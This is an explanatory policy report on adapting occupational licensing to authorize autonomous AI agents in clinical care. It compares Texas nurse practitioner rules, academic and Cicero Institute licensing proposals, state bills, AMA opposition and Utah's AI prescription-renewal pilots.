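# Occupational licensing as a model for authorizing autonomous AI agents

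## What is an occupational license, and what would it mean to give one to an AI agent?

An occupational license is government permission to do a defined kind of work that is illegal to do without it. In the United States, the states issue nearly all of these licenses, which cover physicians, lawyers, plumbers, barbers and a couple of hundred other occupations. A license also specifies which tasks its holder may perform, and sometimes under whose supervision, and a public body can revoke it. Since 2025, physicians, lawyers, think tanks and legislators have proposed using licensing to decide which tasks an AI system may carry out without a person checking each one, and Utah has begun pilots along these lines.

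Nurse practitioners are a clear example of how licensing works. A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with graduate training who examines patients, diagnoses them and prescribes drugs. Much of that work overlaps with a physician's, and states disagree about how much of it a nurse practitioner should do alone, with Texas among the stricter ones.

### The parts of a license

Licensing depends on a ban. The Texas Occupations Code's *License Required* section, for example, forbids anyone to practice or offer to practice nursing without a license, and it reserves titles and abbreviations such as "R.N." for license holders. Nurse practitioners are also subject to the ban on practicing medicine. The Texas Medical Board defines medicine very broadly, to include diagnosing, treating or offering to treat any disease, disorder or injury, which covers a good part of a nurse practitioner's work.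 Texas allows this work by letting physicians delegate it. Under the code's *Authority of Physician to Delegate Certain Medical Acts*, someone who performs a properly delegated medical act is not practicing medicine without a license.

The Texas Board of Nursing's entry requirements for a nurse practitioner license are a registered nurse license, a degree from an accredited advanced nursing program, and national certification in the role and patient group the applicant trained for. According to the board's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a nurse practitioner licensed in another state must still meet every Texas requirement.

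A license's scope of practice is the list of tasks its holder may perform and the conditions on them. These lists can be very detailed. In Texas, a physician may delegate the prescribing of ordinary prescription drugs to a nurse practitioner quite freely. For controlled substances, which have a recognized potential for abuse, the state's delegation code limits most prescriptions to 90 days, including refills, and requires the nurse to consult the physician before authorizing a refill or prescribing for a child under two. The nurse may prescribe the most tightly controlled drugs that physicians can prescribe, such as strong opioids, only in hospitals and hospice care. The American Association of Nurse Practitioners' *State Policy Fact Sheet* for Texas, dated October 2025, reports that nurse practitioners there may sign death certificates but not do-not-resuscitate orders.

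A supervision requirement is a rule that a more fully licensed person must direct, review or be available for someone's work. In Texas, the requirement is a written agreement between the nurse practitioner and a physician. They must name the categories of drugs it covers, plan for emergencies and referrals, review patient charts, and meet at least once a month, but they decide how many charts to review. One physician may hold such agreements with no more than seven nurse practitioners and physician assistants, or the full-time equivalent of seven, though the cap does not apply in hospitals or in practices that serve underserved populations. The physician remains responsible for the delegated acts. Outside the controlled-substance cases, however, the rules don't require the physician to approve a prescription before it reaches the pharmacy.

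Other states require less. AANP's *State Practice Environment* sorts states into three groups. "Restricted" states, including Texas, require career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another health provider. "Reduced" states require a standing collaborative agreement or limit the settings in which nurse practitioners can do some of their work. The remaining states grant full practice authority, the legal right to diagnose, treat and prescribe without physician supervision. Becker's *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state*, citing AANP figures, lists 27 states and Washington, D.C., in the last group in 2026.

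A license also expires. Nurse practitioners in Texas must renew theirs every two years, and the Texas Board of Nursing requires at least 400 hours of practice in the role and 20 hours of continuing education. Maintaining national certification can substitute for those 20 hours. Those who prescribe drugs need five more hours of education on drug treatment, and those who prescribe controlled substances need another three. These requirements do not include a review of how patients fared.

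A licensing board oversees all this. The governor appoints the 15 members of the Texas Board of Nursing with the senate's consent. The Texas Occupations Code's *Board Membership* section reserves seven of the seats for nurses, three for nursing faculty, and five for the public. Physicians hold 12 of the 19 seats on the Texas Medical Board. A nurse practitioner and a supervising physician therefore answer to different boards, each with a majority from its own profession.

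Boards learn of possible misconduct through complaints and, in Texas, through reports that nurses, their employers, liability insurers and prosecutors must make. The Texas Occupations Code's *Grounds for Disciplinary Action* include breaking the nursing law, obtaining a license by fraud, and a felony conviction. Under the Code's *Disciplinary Authority of Board; Methods of Discipline*, the board can issue a written warning or public reprimand, impose a fine, or suspend or revoke the nurse's license. It can also bar a nurse from a single activity while letting her continue the rest of her practice, order remedial education, or require her to work for a period under a colleague the board chooses.

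### Licensing, certification and registration

Governments have two milder instruments than licensing. Certification reserves a title or seal for people who meet a standard, but others may still do the work. Registration requires people to give their name and details to an authority, without testing their competence. The OECD background paper *Competition and Regulation in the Professions and Occupations* (2024) and *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States* (Carollo, Hicks and colleagues, 2025) both define the terms this way.

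The word "certification" causes some confusion because in American usage it often means a credential from a private body. The nurse practitioner's national certification is one such credential. It does not by itself entitle anyone to treat a patient in Texas, but the state has made it one of the conditions for a license.

How a state regulates an occupation is related to the nature of the work. Carollo and colleagues scored occupations by the tasks workers perform and compared the scores with the laws in force in 2020. States tended to license work that was both risky and complex. They tended to certify work that was complex but not especially risky, where customers mainly need help telling good practitioners from bad. They tended to register work that was risky but simple. A state that wanted to regulate AI agents would face the same choice, and licensing would be the most demanding option.

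Licensing is far more common than certification alone. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Certification and licensing status of the employed by occupation, 2025 annual averages*, the latest official count, 21.6% of employed Americans held a license and another 2.5% held only a certification. (The average covers eleven months because a government shutdown stopped the October survey.) Licensing is familiar in medicine and law but much less so in the software industry. The share with a license was 71.3% among healthcare practitioners and technicians and 59.8% in legal occupations. Among computer and mathematical workers, the group that includes most of the people who build AI systems, it was 6.4%, and a slightly larger share held only a certification.

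Europe is similar overall, at about 22% of the labor force according to the OECD, but the share ranges from 14% in Denmark to 33% in Germany. American states vary about as much. An older count cited by the OECD found over 1,100 occupations that some state regulated through a license, certificate or register, but under 60 that all the states regulated.

### Where the laws came from

Licensing on this scale is fairly recent. Wright, in *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War*, surveyed some 15,000 early statutes and found modern licensing requirements only for doctors, lawyers and ship pilots. Most other "licenses" of the period were either a kind of tax or a control on trades that legislators thought sinful. The early rules were weak even for physicians. Carollo and colleagues point out that private medical societies did much of the licensing, and that practicing without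 a license was typically legal, though an unlicensed physician could not sue for unpaid fees.

State boards with real entry requirements began to appear in the late nineteenth century. Carollo and colleagues followed more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020 and estimate that licensing laws covered about 6% of workers in 1950 and more than 20% by 2020. These figures count jobs that fall under a licensing law, so they are not strictly comparable with the official survey, which asks people whether they hold a license. The growth of the service economy explains only part of the rise. If states had passed no new licensing laws after 1950, coverage would have reached about 12%. The passage of new laws peaked in the early 1970s, and since 2000 most of the growth in coverage has come from hiring in occupations that already required a license.

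The evidence supports both of the usual explanations for why legislators regulated occupations, protecting the public and protecting the profession. Riskier and more complex occupations were more likely to be regulated, and tended to be regulated earlier. But Carollo and colleagues also found that markets where immigration brought in more competitors were more likely to become regulated. In nine large occupations, including medicine, law and nursing, the founding of a state professional association raised the probability of regulation by over 20 percentage points within five years. The founding of a national association had no such direct effect, which is consistent with state governments making the decisions.

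States eventually replaced more than half of their certification and registration laws with licenses. They permanently repealed fewer than 5% of all the policies in the data, and several of those repeals covered occupations that had nearly disappeared, such as horseshoers and watchmakers. This record suggests that a new license proposed as a temporary measure may become permanent.

Medicine set the pattern for much of later licensing. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reports in *A Brief History of Occupational Licensing* that by the last quarter of the nineteenth century more than half of the states required a license to practice as a physician, dentist or pharmacist. The Supreme Court upheld such laws in 1889, in *Dent v. West Virginia*. But a license meant little while commercial schools sold medical degrees to almost anyone who could pay. In 1910 the educator Abraham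 Flexner published a survey of all 155 medical schools in the United States and Canada for the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching. The Flexner Report described schools without working laboratories or access to a hospital, and recommended that the United States keep only 31. The American Medical Association was already grading schools, and state boards increasingly refused to examine graduates of the poor ones, which gave the boards power over the schools as well as the candidates. Dozens of schools closed or merged, including five of the seven that trained Black physicians. The decline had begun before 1910, but the report hastened it. The surviving schools taught far better medicine and produced fewer doctors.

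### What "licensing AI" can mean

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, including actions outside the conversation. For example, an agent might receive a refill request, read the patient's record, decide whether the refill is safe and send the order to a pharmacy. A chatbot that explains what a blood-pressure drug does is not acting as an agent in this sense.

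Such a system acts unsupervised when no person approves the specific action before it takes effect. This is broader than the everyday and legal meanings of "unsupervised", because review after the fact does not count as supervision. If a physician reviews a sample of the agent's refills at the end of the month, the agent still sent them unsupervised. By the same test, the Texas nurse practitioner writes most prescriptions unsupervised, even though the law requires supervision for an entire career. Much of the interest in the licensing model comes from this arrangement, in which someone may act alone within limits while another person reviews the work later and is responsible for it.

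People who speak of "licensing AI" may have any of four things in mind:

- A license for the agent itself. A regulator permits a particular system, perhaps a particular version of it, to perform listed tasks under stated conditions, much as Texas lets a nurse practitioner prescribe some drugs and not others.
- A license for the company that operates the agent, such as a hospital or a telehealth firm. This resembles a business license, which attaches to an establishment, whereas an occupational license attaches to an individual who has usually had to demonstrate competence.
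- A license for the developer who trains the underlying model. Here the permission covers building or releasing the model, whatever anyone later uses it for. The closest counterpart in nursing is the accreditation of the school.
- A license for the human who supervises the agent. A physician who checks an agent's prescriptions already holds one, and a state could add a credential in overseeing machines. The agent gains no authority of its own.

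The subject here is permission for the agent and for the company that operates it, which are hard to separate in practice. Software cannot sign an application, pay a fine or appear at a hearing, so a company must hold the agent's license, and a company's license means little unless it specifies what the agent may do. Developers and supervisors matter to the extent that the permission depends on them.

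Licensing law developed to regulate people, and agents differ from people in several ways that affect whether it can be adapted to them. One model can run as thousands of copies at once, so a single license might cover the equivalent of a whole workforce. The developer or operator can change an agent overnight, so the system at work the next morning may not be the one that passed the examination. A nurse who misunderstands a drug interaction endangers that nurse's own patients, but the same misunderstanding in an agent can recur wherever the agent is running. A suspended nurse loses income and reputation, and that prospect presumably makes nurses more careful. An agent has no career to lose, so any such pressure has to fall on the company or the people behind it.

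## Who proposes to license AI agents, and what would the license contain?

Most of the detailed proposals for licensing AI agents concern medicine. Academic physicians and health-policy researchers have generally proposed a federal license for the AI system itself. The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, has written a model bill under which a state would license the company that operates the system. Legislators in Iowa and Idaho introduced versions of it in 2026. All of these proposals would allow software to do some clinical work unsupervised, which the American Medical Association (AMA) opposes.

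An early paper on the idea, *The Regulation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), suggested that regulators treat generative AI in medicine more like a clinician than like a device. It was written by David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology, and Bakul Patel, a former digital-health official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

### A license for the system

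*Software as a Medical Practitioner*, by Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra (2025), develops the comparison with occupational licensing into a design for licensing clinical AI. The FDA regulates clinical AI as "software as a medical device" and has cleared more than 1,000 tools, mostly for narrow tasks. That process suits generative AI poorly because generative AI can move from one task to another. Responsibility is also harder to trace. According to a summary of the proposal by Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, one company may build the underlying model, another may fine-tune it and a third may supply plug-ins.

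The design follows a physician's career. A system would first take "AI national board examinations", technical tests of predefined competencies. If it passed, it would enter a supervised pilot, the counterpart to residency, at an accredited health system with AI expertise. The license would then list the functions the system may perform, for which patients, and with how much autonomy. It would come with guidance for the supervising clinician on each function.

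Hospitals would add a second layer of permission, as they do for people. A licensed surgeon still needs a hospital's approval to perform particular operations there. A hospital's AI committee would choose which of the licensed functions a system may perform there, track the results, and switch the system off if it missed set thresholds. Local approval matters because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another.

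Every year the developer would retest the system on updated benchmarks and report its clinical performance. Texas does not ask nurse practitioners for such a report when they renew their licenses. "Digital boards" would handle complaints and keep a public database of disciplined models. They could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke its license. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under restricted licenses and for riskier functions. The developer would be liable for lower-risk functions that the system performs more independently, which would give the developer a reason not to seek more autonomy than the system can handle.

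Bressman and colleagues would prefer to give all this to a new federal board. As a fallback, they would have the FDA assess systems before they reach the market, so that developers need not apply to 50 states, and have state medical boards handle continuing oversight and discipline. They caution that independent practice "may still be a stretch". In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the proposal "a clever thought experiment".

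Five months later, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel, 2026) applied the model to agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Its argument is based on the shortage of physicians. Bergman told Penn LDI in an interview that using AI to help existing clinicians work faster cannot make up for tens of thousands of missing physicians, because the number of clinicians still limits how much care they can give. By this reasoning, only systems that handle a defined part of care with little or no supervision add capacity.

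Bergman's example is a rural health center that has lost most or all of its physicians. To work there, an AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty board examinations. This standard is higher than the one for physicians, who only have to pass, but it leaves open whether examination scores predict how an AI system will treat patients. The system would then work in the clinic, with clinicians supervising it and reviewing its cases, until it had performed adequately on a set number of patients. After that, it would receive a renewable license, lasting one or two years, for a defined scope of work in that setting. The license might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe without a clinician. It would hand over any case that looked serious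 or fell outside its scope.

A system that needs a clinician for every prescription still depends on clinicians, whom the health center cannot find. It might resolve some routine cases on the spot, as Bergman expects, but closing the shortage would take much broader licenses than the one in this example.

The proposal calls on Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services, funded by fees from developers. Specialty boards and the bodies that accredit hospitals and residency programs would help set the benchmarks. The office's certification would bind the states. Bergman would have states leave testing clinical competence to the office and concentrate on scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage. That division could leave the states with most of the power, because a state could accept that an AI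 system is competent and still restrict what it may do, as Texas does with nationally certified nurse practitioners.

Bergman also argues that licensing the developer would not be enough. A 2026 White House executive order suggested voluntary federal review of some of the most powerful models before release. Bergman considers that the wrong level for medicine, because the clinical risk arises where someone deploys a system. A vendor's FDA-style evidence may not apply to a particular hospital either. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning tool, as proof that good results reported by a vendor do not guarantee good results in a hospital's own patients.

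### A license for the company

The Cicero Institute, founded by the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, proposes a model bill for state legislatures, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The bill would instead license "a corporate or legal entity" that operates a clinical AI service. It calls this entity an AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider and treats it as a new kind of healthcare provider. The terms below come from version 2.0, dated August 17, 2026. An earlier version, the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), appeared in January.

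Whether a service needs a license depends on how much it does by itself and how serious the patient's condition is. The bill distinguishes four roles. Informational AI supplies data without suggesting action. Advisory AI suggests diagnoses or treatments to a clinician or a patient, who decides what to do. Supervised autonomous AI carries out a clinical action while a licensed clinician can intervene. Fully autonomous AI diagnoses, treats or prescribes without human involvement in each case. The levels L1 to L3 in the grid are "autonomy modifiers" attached to the license.

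| Type of care or condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | No license | No license | No license, or L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | No license | No license | L2 | L3 |
| Critical and time-sensitive | No license | L1 | L2 | L3 |

The exemptions are wide. An app that suggests a change of treatment to a patient with stable diabetes, and leaves the decision to the patient, would need no license. Even in critical cases, advisory AI needs one only if people rely on it as a substitute for their own clinical judgment. "Supervised" is also defined loosely. A clinician at level L2 must be able to intervene but does not have to approve an action first, so many L2 systems would be acting unsupervised in the sense used here. At the top level, the grid does not distinguish by seriousness.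 A system that provides routine preventive care alone and one that treats heart attacks alone would both need L3, and the state could set different requirements for them only through the benchmarks and the approved scope.

To apply, a company must show malpractice insurance comparable to that of human specialists, adjusted for the number of patients it sees, and post a bond of at least $50,000. Anyone who owns 10% or more of the company must undergo a criminal background check. The company must have a plan for closing down that includes transferring patient data to a successor within 72 hours. It must also name a responsible official and, for L2 and L3, a licensed physician as medical director. The medical director oversees safety protocols, escalation and quality, but does not count as practicing medicine in individual encounters. Texas caps how many nurse practitioners one physician may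 supervise, but the bill has no similar cap for medical directors, so one director could oversee any number of AI encounters.

The bill requires the state licensing agency to publish performance benchmarks but does not specify an examination. To meet them, a system must perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. The agency may accept outside accreditation as evidence that a system does so.

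The agency then has 30 days to tell an applicant what is missing, or the application counts as complete. It must grant or deny the license within the next 90 days, or 120 if the application needs a full ethics review. If it misses that deadline, the company automatically receives a provisional license once its responsible official swears, under penalty of perjury, that it meets the insurance, safety and other requirements. The provisional license lasts 90 days or until the agency decides, whichever comes first. A company could therefore begin treating patients about four months after applying without anyone at the agency having judged its safety evidence. The bill makes no exception for fully autonomous services.

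New licensees normally spend at least two years on a provisional license, in what the bill calls a regulatory sandbox. The term usually refers to a government program that temporarily suspends specific rules for a firm, and Utah's prescription pilots run under one. During the provisional period, the agency may limit a service to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients. It may also require physicians to review a set number of cases before it loosens supervision.

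With consent and a physician's referral or attestation, a company may treat patients beyond its geographic and volume limits if they live in an area with a shortage of health professionals, have multiple chronic conditions, or cannot see a suitable clinician soon enough, among other grounds. Since the bill's purpose is to relieve shortages, a good share of its intended patients would qualify for this exception. Restrictions on which conditions the system may treat would still apply.

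After two years, the company can apply for a full license, which the agency grants if the system has met the human benchmarks and any other published safety benchmarks. The agency may grant the license sooner if the evidence is clear. A company can also use its sandbox data to apply to move from L2 to L3. At either level, its systems may order prescription drugs other than controlled substances.

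Under the bill, a licensed company must submit annual performance reports and report adverse events. The agency can reprimand it, fine it, restrict its license, put it on probation, or suspend or revoke the license, including when the system's performance deteriorates. The company does not have to retest a changed model before putting it into use, but it must keep a record of every version for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. The record-keeping requirement does not cover components the company cannot inspect, "such as general purpose large language models", which do most of the reasoning in many agents.

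Under the bill, patients must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and at L3 they must acknowledge that it works without routine human oversight. The bill also caps non-economic damages, such as compensation for pain, for companies in the sandbox that substantially comply with the rules, except in cases of gross negligence or willful misconduct. State-regulated insurers may not refuse to pay for a medically necessary service solely because a licensed AI company provided it.

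The Cicero Institute mainly argues that people will use medical AI whatever legislators do. Its summary of the bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act*, describes consumer apps as "flooding the market with zero oversight" and leaving patients without recourse when the apps go wrong. Licensed companies would carry insurance and answer to a regulator. This is a fair point about services that take clinical actions, but the bill would change nothing for many advisory apps.

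### How the designs compare

| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| License holder | The AI system | The AI system, in a particular setting | The company that operates it |
| Entry test | New national examinations for AI | Human median or better on physicians' examinations | State benchmarks based on a prudent human practitioner |
| Trial period | Supervised pilot at an accredited health system | Supervised work with a set number of patients | Provisional license, normally two years |
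| Scope | Listed functions, patients and degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in one setting | Type of service, autonomy level and validated uses |
| Supervision | Set for each function | Case review during the trial, then as the license specifies | Clinician able to intervene at L2; no routine oversight at L3 |
| Renewal | Annual retest and performance report | Every one or two years | Annual performance report; agency sets renewal rules |
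| Sanctions | Probation, required patches, suspension, revocation | Enforcement mainly by states | Fines, probation, restriction, suspension, revocation |
| Level of government | Federal board, or the FDA with state boards | Federal certification that binds states | State |

The designs differ most in whether a system may practice while its risks are uncertain. Under both academic proposals, a system that has not passed its tests cannot practice, however long the regulator takes. The Cicero bill presumes that AI services within its scope are authorized unless someone identifies a specific, data-backed risk, and it makes rules restricting them hard to adopt. Delay can harm patients who have no other care, but small state agencies facing technically difficult applications are the most likely to miss their deadlines.

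The choice between federal and state licensing is partly about whether AI services need FDA clearance. The Cicero bill's "Class A" license is for services that do not rely on FDA clearance, on the theory that states regulate the practice of medicine and an AI service can count as practice. The Cicero Institute's *Unleashing Clinical AI* pitches this to startups and investors as a way to deploy products "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". But a state cannot decide alone whether a product needs clearance. By its own terms, the bill does not authorize conduct that federal law expressly prohibits, so a Class A license would offer little protection if the FDA decided that the product was an unapproved device.

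The FDA may adopt part of the licensing model. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (August 2026) describes a discussion paper in which the agency considers a "competency-based approach" to devices that use generative AI. The FDA says it drew the idea from how physicians are trained and evaluated. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the proposal would also sort devices by autonomy and the harm a wrong output could cause, which is close to the Cicero grid. The paper is a nonbinding request for comments. If the FDA followed through, AI systems could face something like a licensing examination without any state issuing a license.

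### The bills in Iowa, Idaho and Congress

The Iowa Legislature's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) closely follows the Cicero model, with the same autonomy levels, 30- and 90-day deadlines and automatic provisional license. Under the bill, a new board of autonomous medical practice would decide on licenses, whereas in Cicero's August version the head of the state licensing agency decides and the board advises.

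The Iowa text requires a license for supervised autonomous AI when a condition is "both chronic and noncritical" or "both critical and time sensitive". Read literally, this omits a simple urinary tract infection, which is neither chronic nor critical. Cicero's August version closes this gap in the grid by covering conditions that are chronic "and/or" non-critical.

House lawmakers advanced the Iowa bill in March 2026. *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026) reports that a Cicero lobbyist was the only person who spoke in support. In Idaho, the House Ways and Means Committee introduced House Bill 945 on March 25. The last action listed on BillTrack50's legislative tracking page, *H0945* (2026), is a House Business Committee meeting on March 27. Neither bill is known to have become law.

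The model may still spread. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses that circulates model bills, has posted its *Clinical AI Services Act* as a draft. Its task forces vote on such drafts, and ALEC removes those that fail from its website.

The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025, which has not become law, would let an AI system qualify under federal law as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, if the state authorizes it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorized it. The bill would remove one legal obstacle but would not create a license, leaving states to design whatever license they wanted.

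### The opponents

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants physicians to stay in charge. At its annual meeting in June 2026, it adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. In November, it announced new licensing policy under the title *Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI*. In a press release that month, the AMA distinguished AI as a tool that supports healthcare from the practice of medicine.

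A ban on licensing AI "as a physician" would not by itself rule out most of the proposals. The Cicero bill creates a separate type of provider that must tell patients it is an AI system. Rittenberg and colleagues read Bressman's proposal as a license for advanced practitioners, the group that includes nurse practitioners. The AMA's June policies are the greater obstacle because they are incompatible with a fully autonomous service. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), submitted to the same meeting, targeted licensing more directly. It called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards, the boards' national association, from enabling independent licenses for AI "providers".

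The AMA has also left some room for AI to gain authority. It published a governance framework for agentic AI in October 2026. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework sets out four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensure. The framework sounds closer to the graduated permission in the academic proposals than the November headline does.

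John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made the case for physicians to Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Whyte doubted that anyone with chest pain would want an AI model to treat them in an emergency room. But chest pain is about the hardest case for autonomous AI, so it is little help in deciding who should renew a stable blood-pressure prescription. Whyte also argued that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine, which he called "an art". This argument could help the other side, because there is less reason to reserve a task for physicians if it is not the practice of medicine. It also fits poorly with laws such as Texas's, which count diagnosing any disease as practicing medicine.

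Whyte was responding in part to an August 2026 opinion piece in *JAMA* by Emanuel, who co-wrote the Bergman proposal, and others. They argued that generative AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at several cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing treatments, and that keeping people in the loop may worsen outcomes. They expect superior autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical work by 2030. Physicians and the investors to whom Cicero markets its bill both have an economic interest in how this dispute ends.

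In Iowa, the Independent Physician Group objected on narrower grounds. Its lobbyist, Dennis Tibben, told lawmakers that someone with healthcare training should serve as a safety check, especially while the models are so new, and that existing licensing boards already have rules that evolve with medicine. Requiring a medical director does not resolve his concern about a safety check, because the director doesn't have to review individual cases.

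The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a free-market group that scores legislation, opposed the Idaho bill for the opposite reason. In *House Bill 945*, Miller (2026) scored it −6, criticizing its new board, fees, penalties and powers. Miller mainly objects that some AI services "would newly require state approval before market entry", along with a bond, insurance, background checks and a medical director.

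The strength of this objection depends on the service. States reserve prescribing for licensed people, so an AI system that prescribes drugs by itself already faces a barrier almost everywhere, and a license would open a market to it. But a license would be a new barrier for an app that already advises patients directly about urgent symptoms and that patients rely on in place of a clinician's judgment. Established companies could absorb the costs of licensing more easily than a small startup.

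## What happened when Utah let AI systems handle prescriptions?

Utah signed temporary agreements with individual companies rather than creating a license for AI systems. The state let the companies' software handle certain prescriptions and promised not to treat this as unlicensed practice. In January 2026, the first company, Doctronic, began using its software to renew existing prescriptions. In early November, a licensed practitioner was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, so the pilot had not yet tested unsupervised prescribing.

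### The agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic offers a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians for $39. The Utah Legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and had it run a regulatory sandbox. The office can relax a rule for a company only if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. All three parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

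Under the agreement, Doctronic's software may authorize a pharmacist to renew a Utah resident's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Division will not enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against these renewals for 12 months, as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedures. The software may not start a new drug or change a dose. It may authorize renewals only for drugs on an attached list of nearly 200, which includes common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression but no controlled substances.

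The promise binds only the Division. An injured patient can still sue Doctronic, other state bodies can still act against it, and federal law still applies. Doctronic also has to cover any claims against the office or the Division that arise from the pilot.

Each renewal goes out under a physician's name. In a separate clause, the Division agreed not to pursue that physician for unprofessional conduct merely for being the named prescriber, provided the physician does not deal directly with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which tell patients that a licensed professional is responsible for their care and that the licensing standards for those professionals "are untouched". A patient could still sue the physician, but the state has given up its usual means of discipline for that act.

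The arrangement gives Doctronic less security than a license would. Utah's office can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, whereas Texas needs grounds to revoke a nurse's license. The agreement covers only one company, one product and one set of tasks, so a competitor with identical software would have to negotiate its own.

### How the software renews a prescription

A patient creates an account, proves their identity, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software matches the name and the drug, then checks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. It asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software approves the renewal and sends it to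 the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The patient pays $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

The software must hand a case to a Utah-licensed physician if Surescripts shows a different dose or schedule, if other information conflicts, or if the case is too complex or suggests a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to Doctronic's physicians. After a limited number of renewals, a patient must see a clinician in person or by video to get more.

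Physicians check the software's work in three phases:

- In phase one, a physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to the pharmacy. The agreement originally applied this to the first 250 patients.
- In phase two, the software sends renewals directly, and physicians review every one afterward. This phase covers the next 1,000 patients.
- In phase three, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month. They also analyze the escalated cases every quarter.

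Phases two and three are both unsupervised in the sense used here, because the patient may have the drug before any physician looks at the case.

The office later made phase one stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the original rule, uneventful renewals of blood-pressure pills could have helped end advance review of blood thinners.

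Every month Doctronic reports how many requests its software accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and the agreement rate for each. The reports also include complaints and a random sample of redacted cases. If a renewal causes harm "of which Participant becomes aware", Doctronic must tell the office, but a patient hospitalized with a drug reaction may never tell the company that renewed the prescription.

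The agreement listed what Doctronic would measure in each phase but did not set a minimum agreement rate or any other standard for passing.

### The evidence Doctronic offered

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, cites *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study that compared Doctronic's AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged that the AI performed better in 36.1% of cases. The study found no clinical hallucinations (invented medical information).

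Doctronic was evaluating its own product, and Matt Pavelle, who signed the agreement as the company's chief executive, co-wrote the study. The study also tested urgent care, which mostly involves new complaints, rather than prescription renewal. Someone renewing a heart drug has usually taken it for a long time, and the danger is that something has changed since the last appointment. The two headline figures imply that in at least 18% of encounters, the AI and the clinician disagreed about the diagnosis but agreed on the treatment. This may be harmless when several minor illnesses call for the same care, but it suggests that matching treatment plans were fairly easy to achieve.

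A March 2026 *JAMA Health Forum* analysis of the pilot found meaningful state guardrails but little evidence from before deployment and open questions about accountability, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

### Legion Health and Nolla Health

Utah's later agreements set numerical standards. Legion Health's pilot covers renewals of psychiatric drugs such as the SSRIs used for depression and anxiety. Nolla Health's pilot covers acne, and its software both chooses the first treatment and renews it.

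| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew nearly 200 common drugs | Renew psychiatric maintenance drugs | Diagnose non-severe acne and prescribe topical drugs |
| Review before each prescription | 250 patients at first, now 250 prescriptions per drug group | 250 requests | 100 patients |
| Review of each prescription afterward | 1,000 patients | 1,000 requests | 500 patients |
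| Long-term review | Monthly sample of 5–10% | Monthly random sample | Regular sample |
| Minimum agreement rate | None in the signed agreement | Above 98%, then above 99% | 95% |

Legion is allowed at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. These limits are strict, but rare errors can still be missed in so few requests. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software may not renew benzodiazepines, antipsychotics or any controlled substance. It must immediately refer patients who show signs of suicidal thinking, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. TechRepublic reports that urgent cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within "24 business hours", which could mean three working days if a business day has eight hours.

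Nolla's pilot is the first in which AI issues initial prescriptions. Utah approved it in October 2026, with prices starting at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Adults submit photographs of their face and answer structured questions, and the software selects from pre-approved treatment pathways. It can prescribe creams and gels such as tretinoin and clindamycin, but not oral drugs. It must turn away or escalate patients who are pregnant, breastfeeding or under 18, or who have severe acne.

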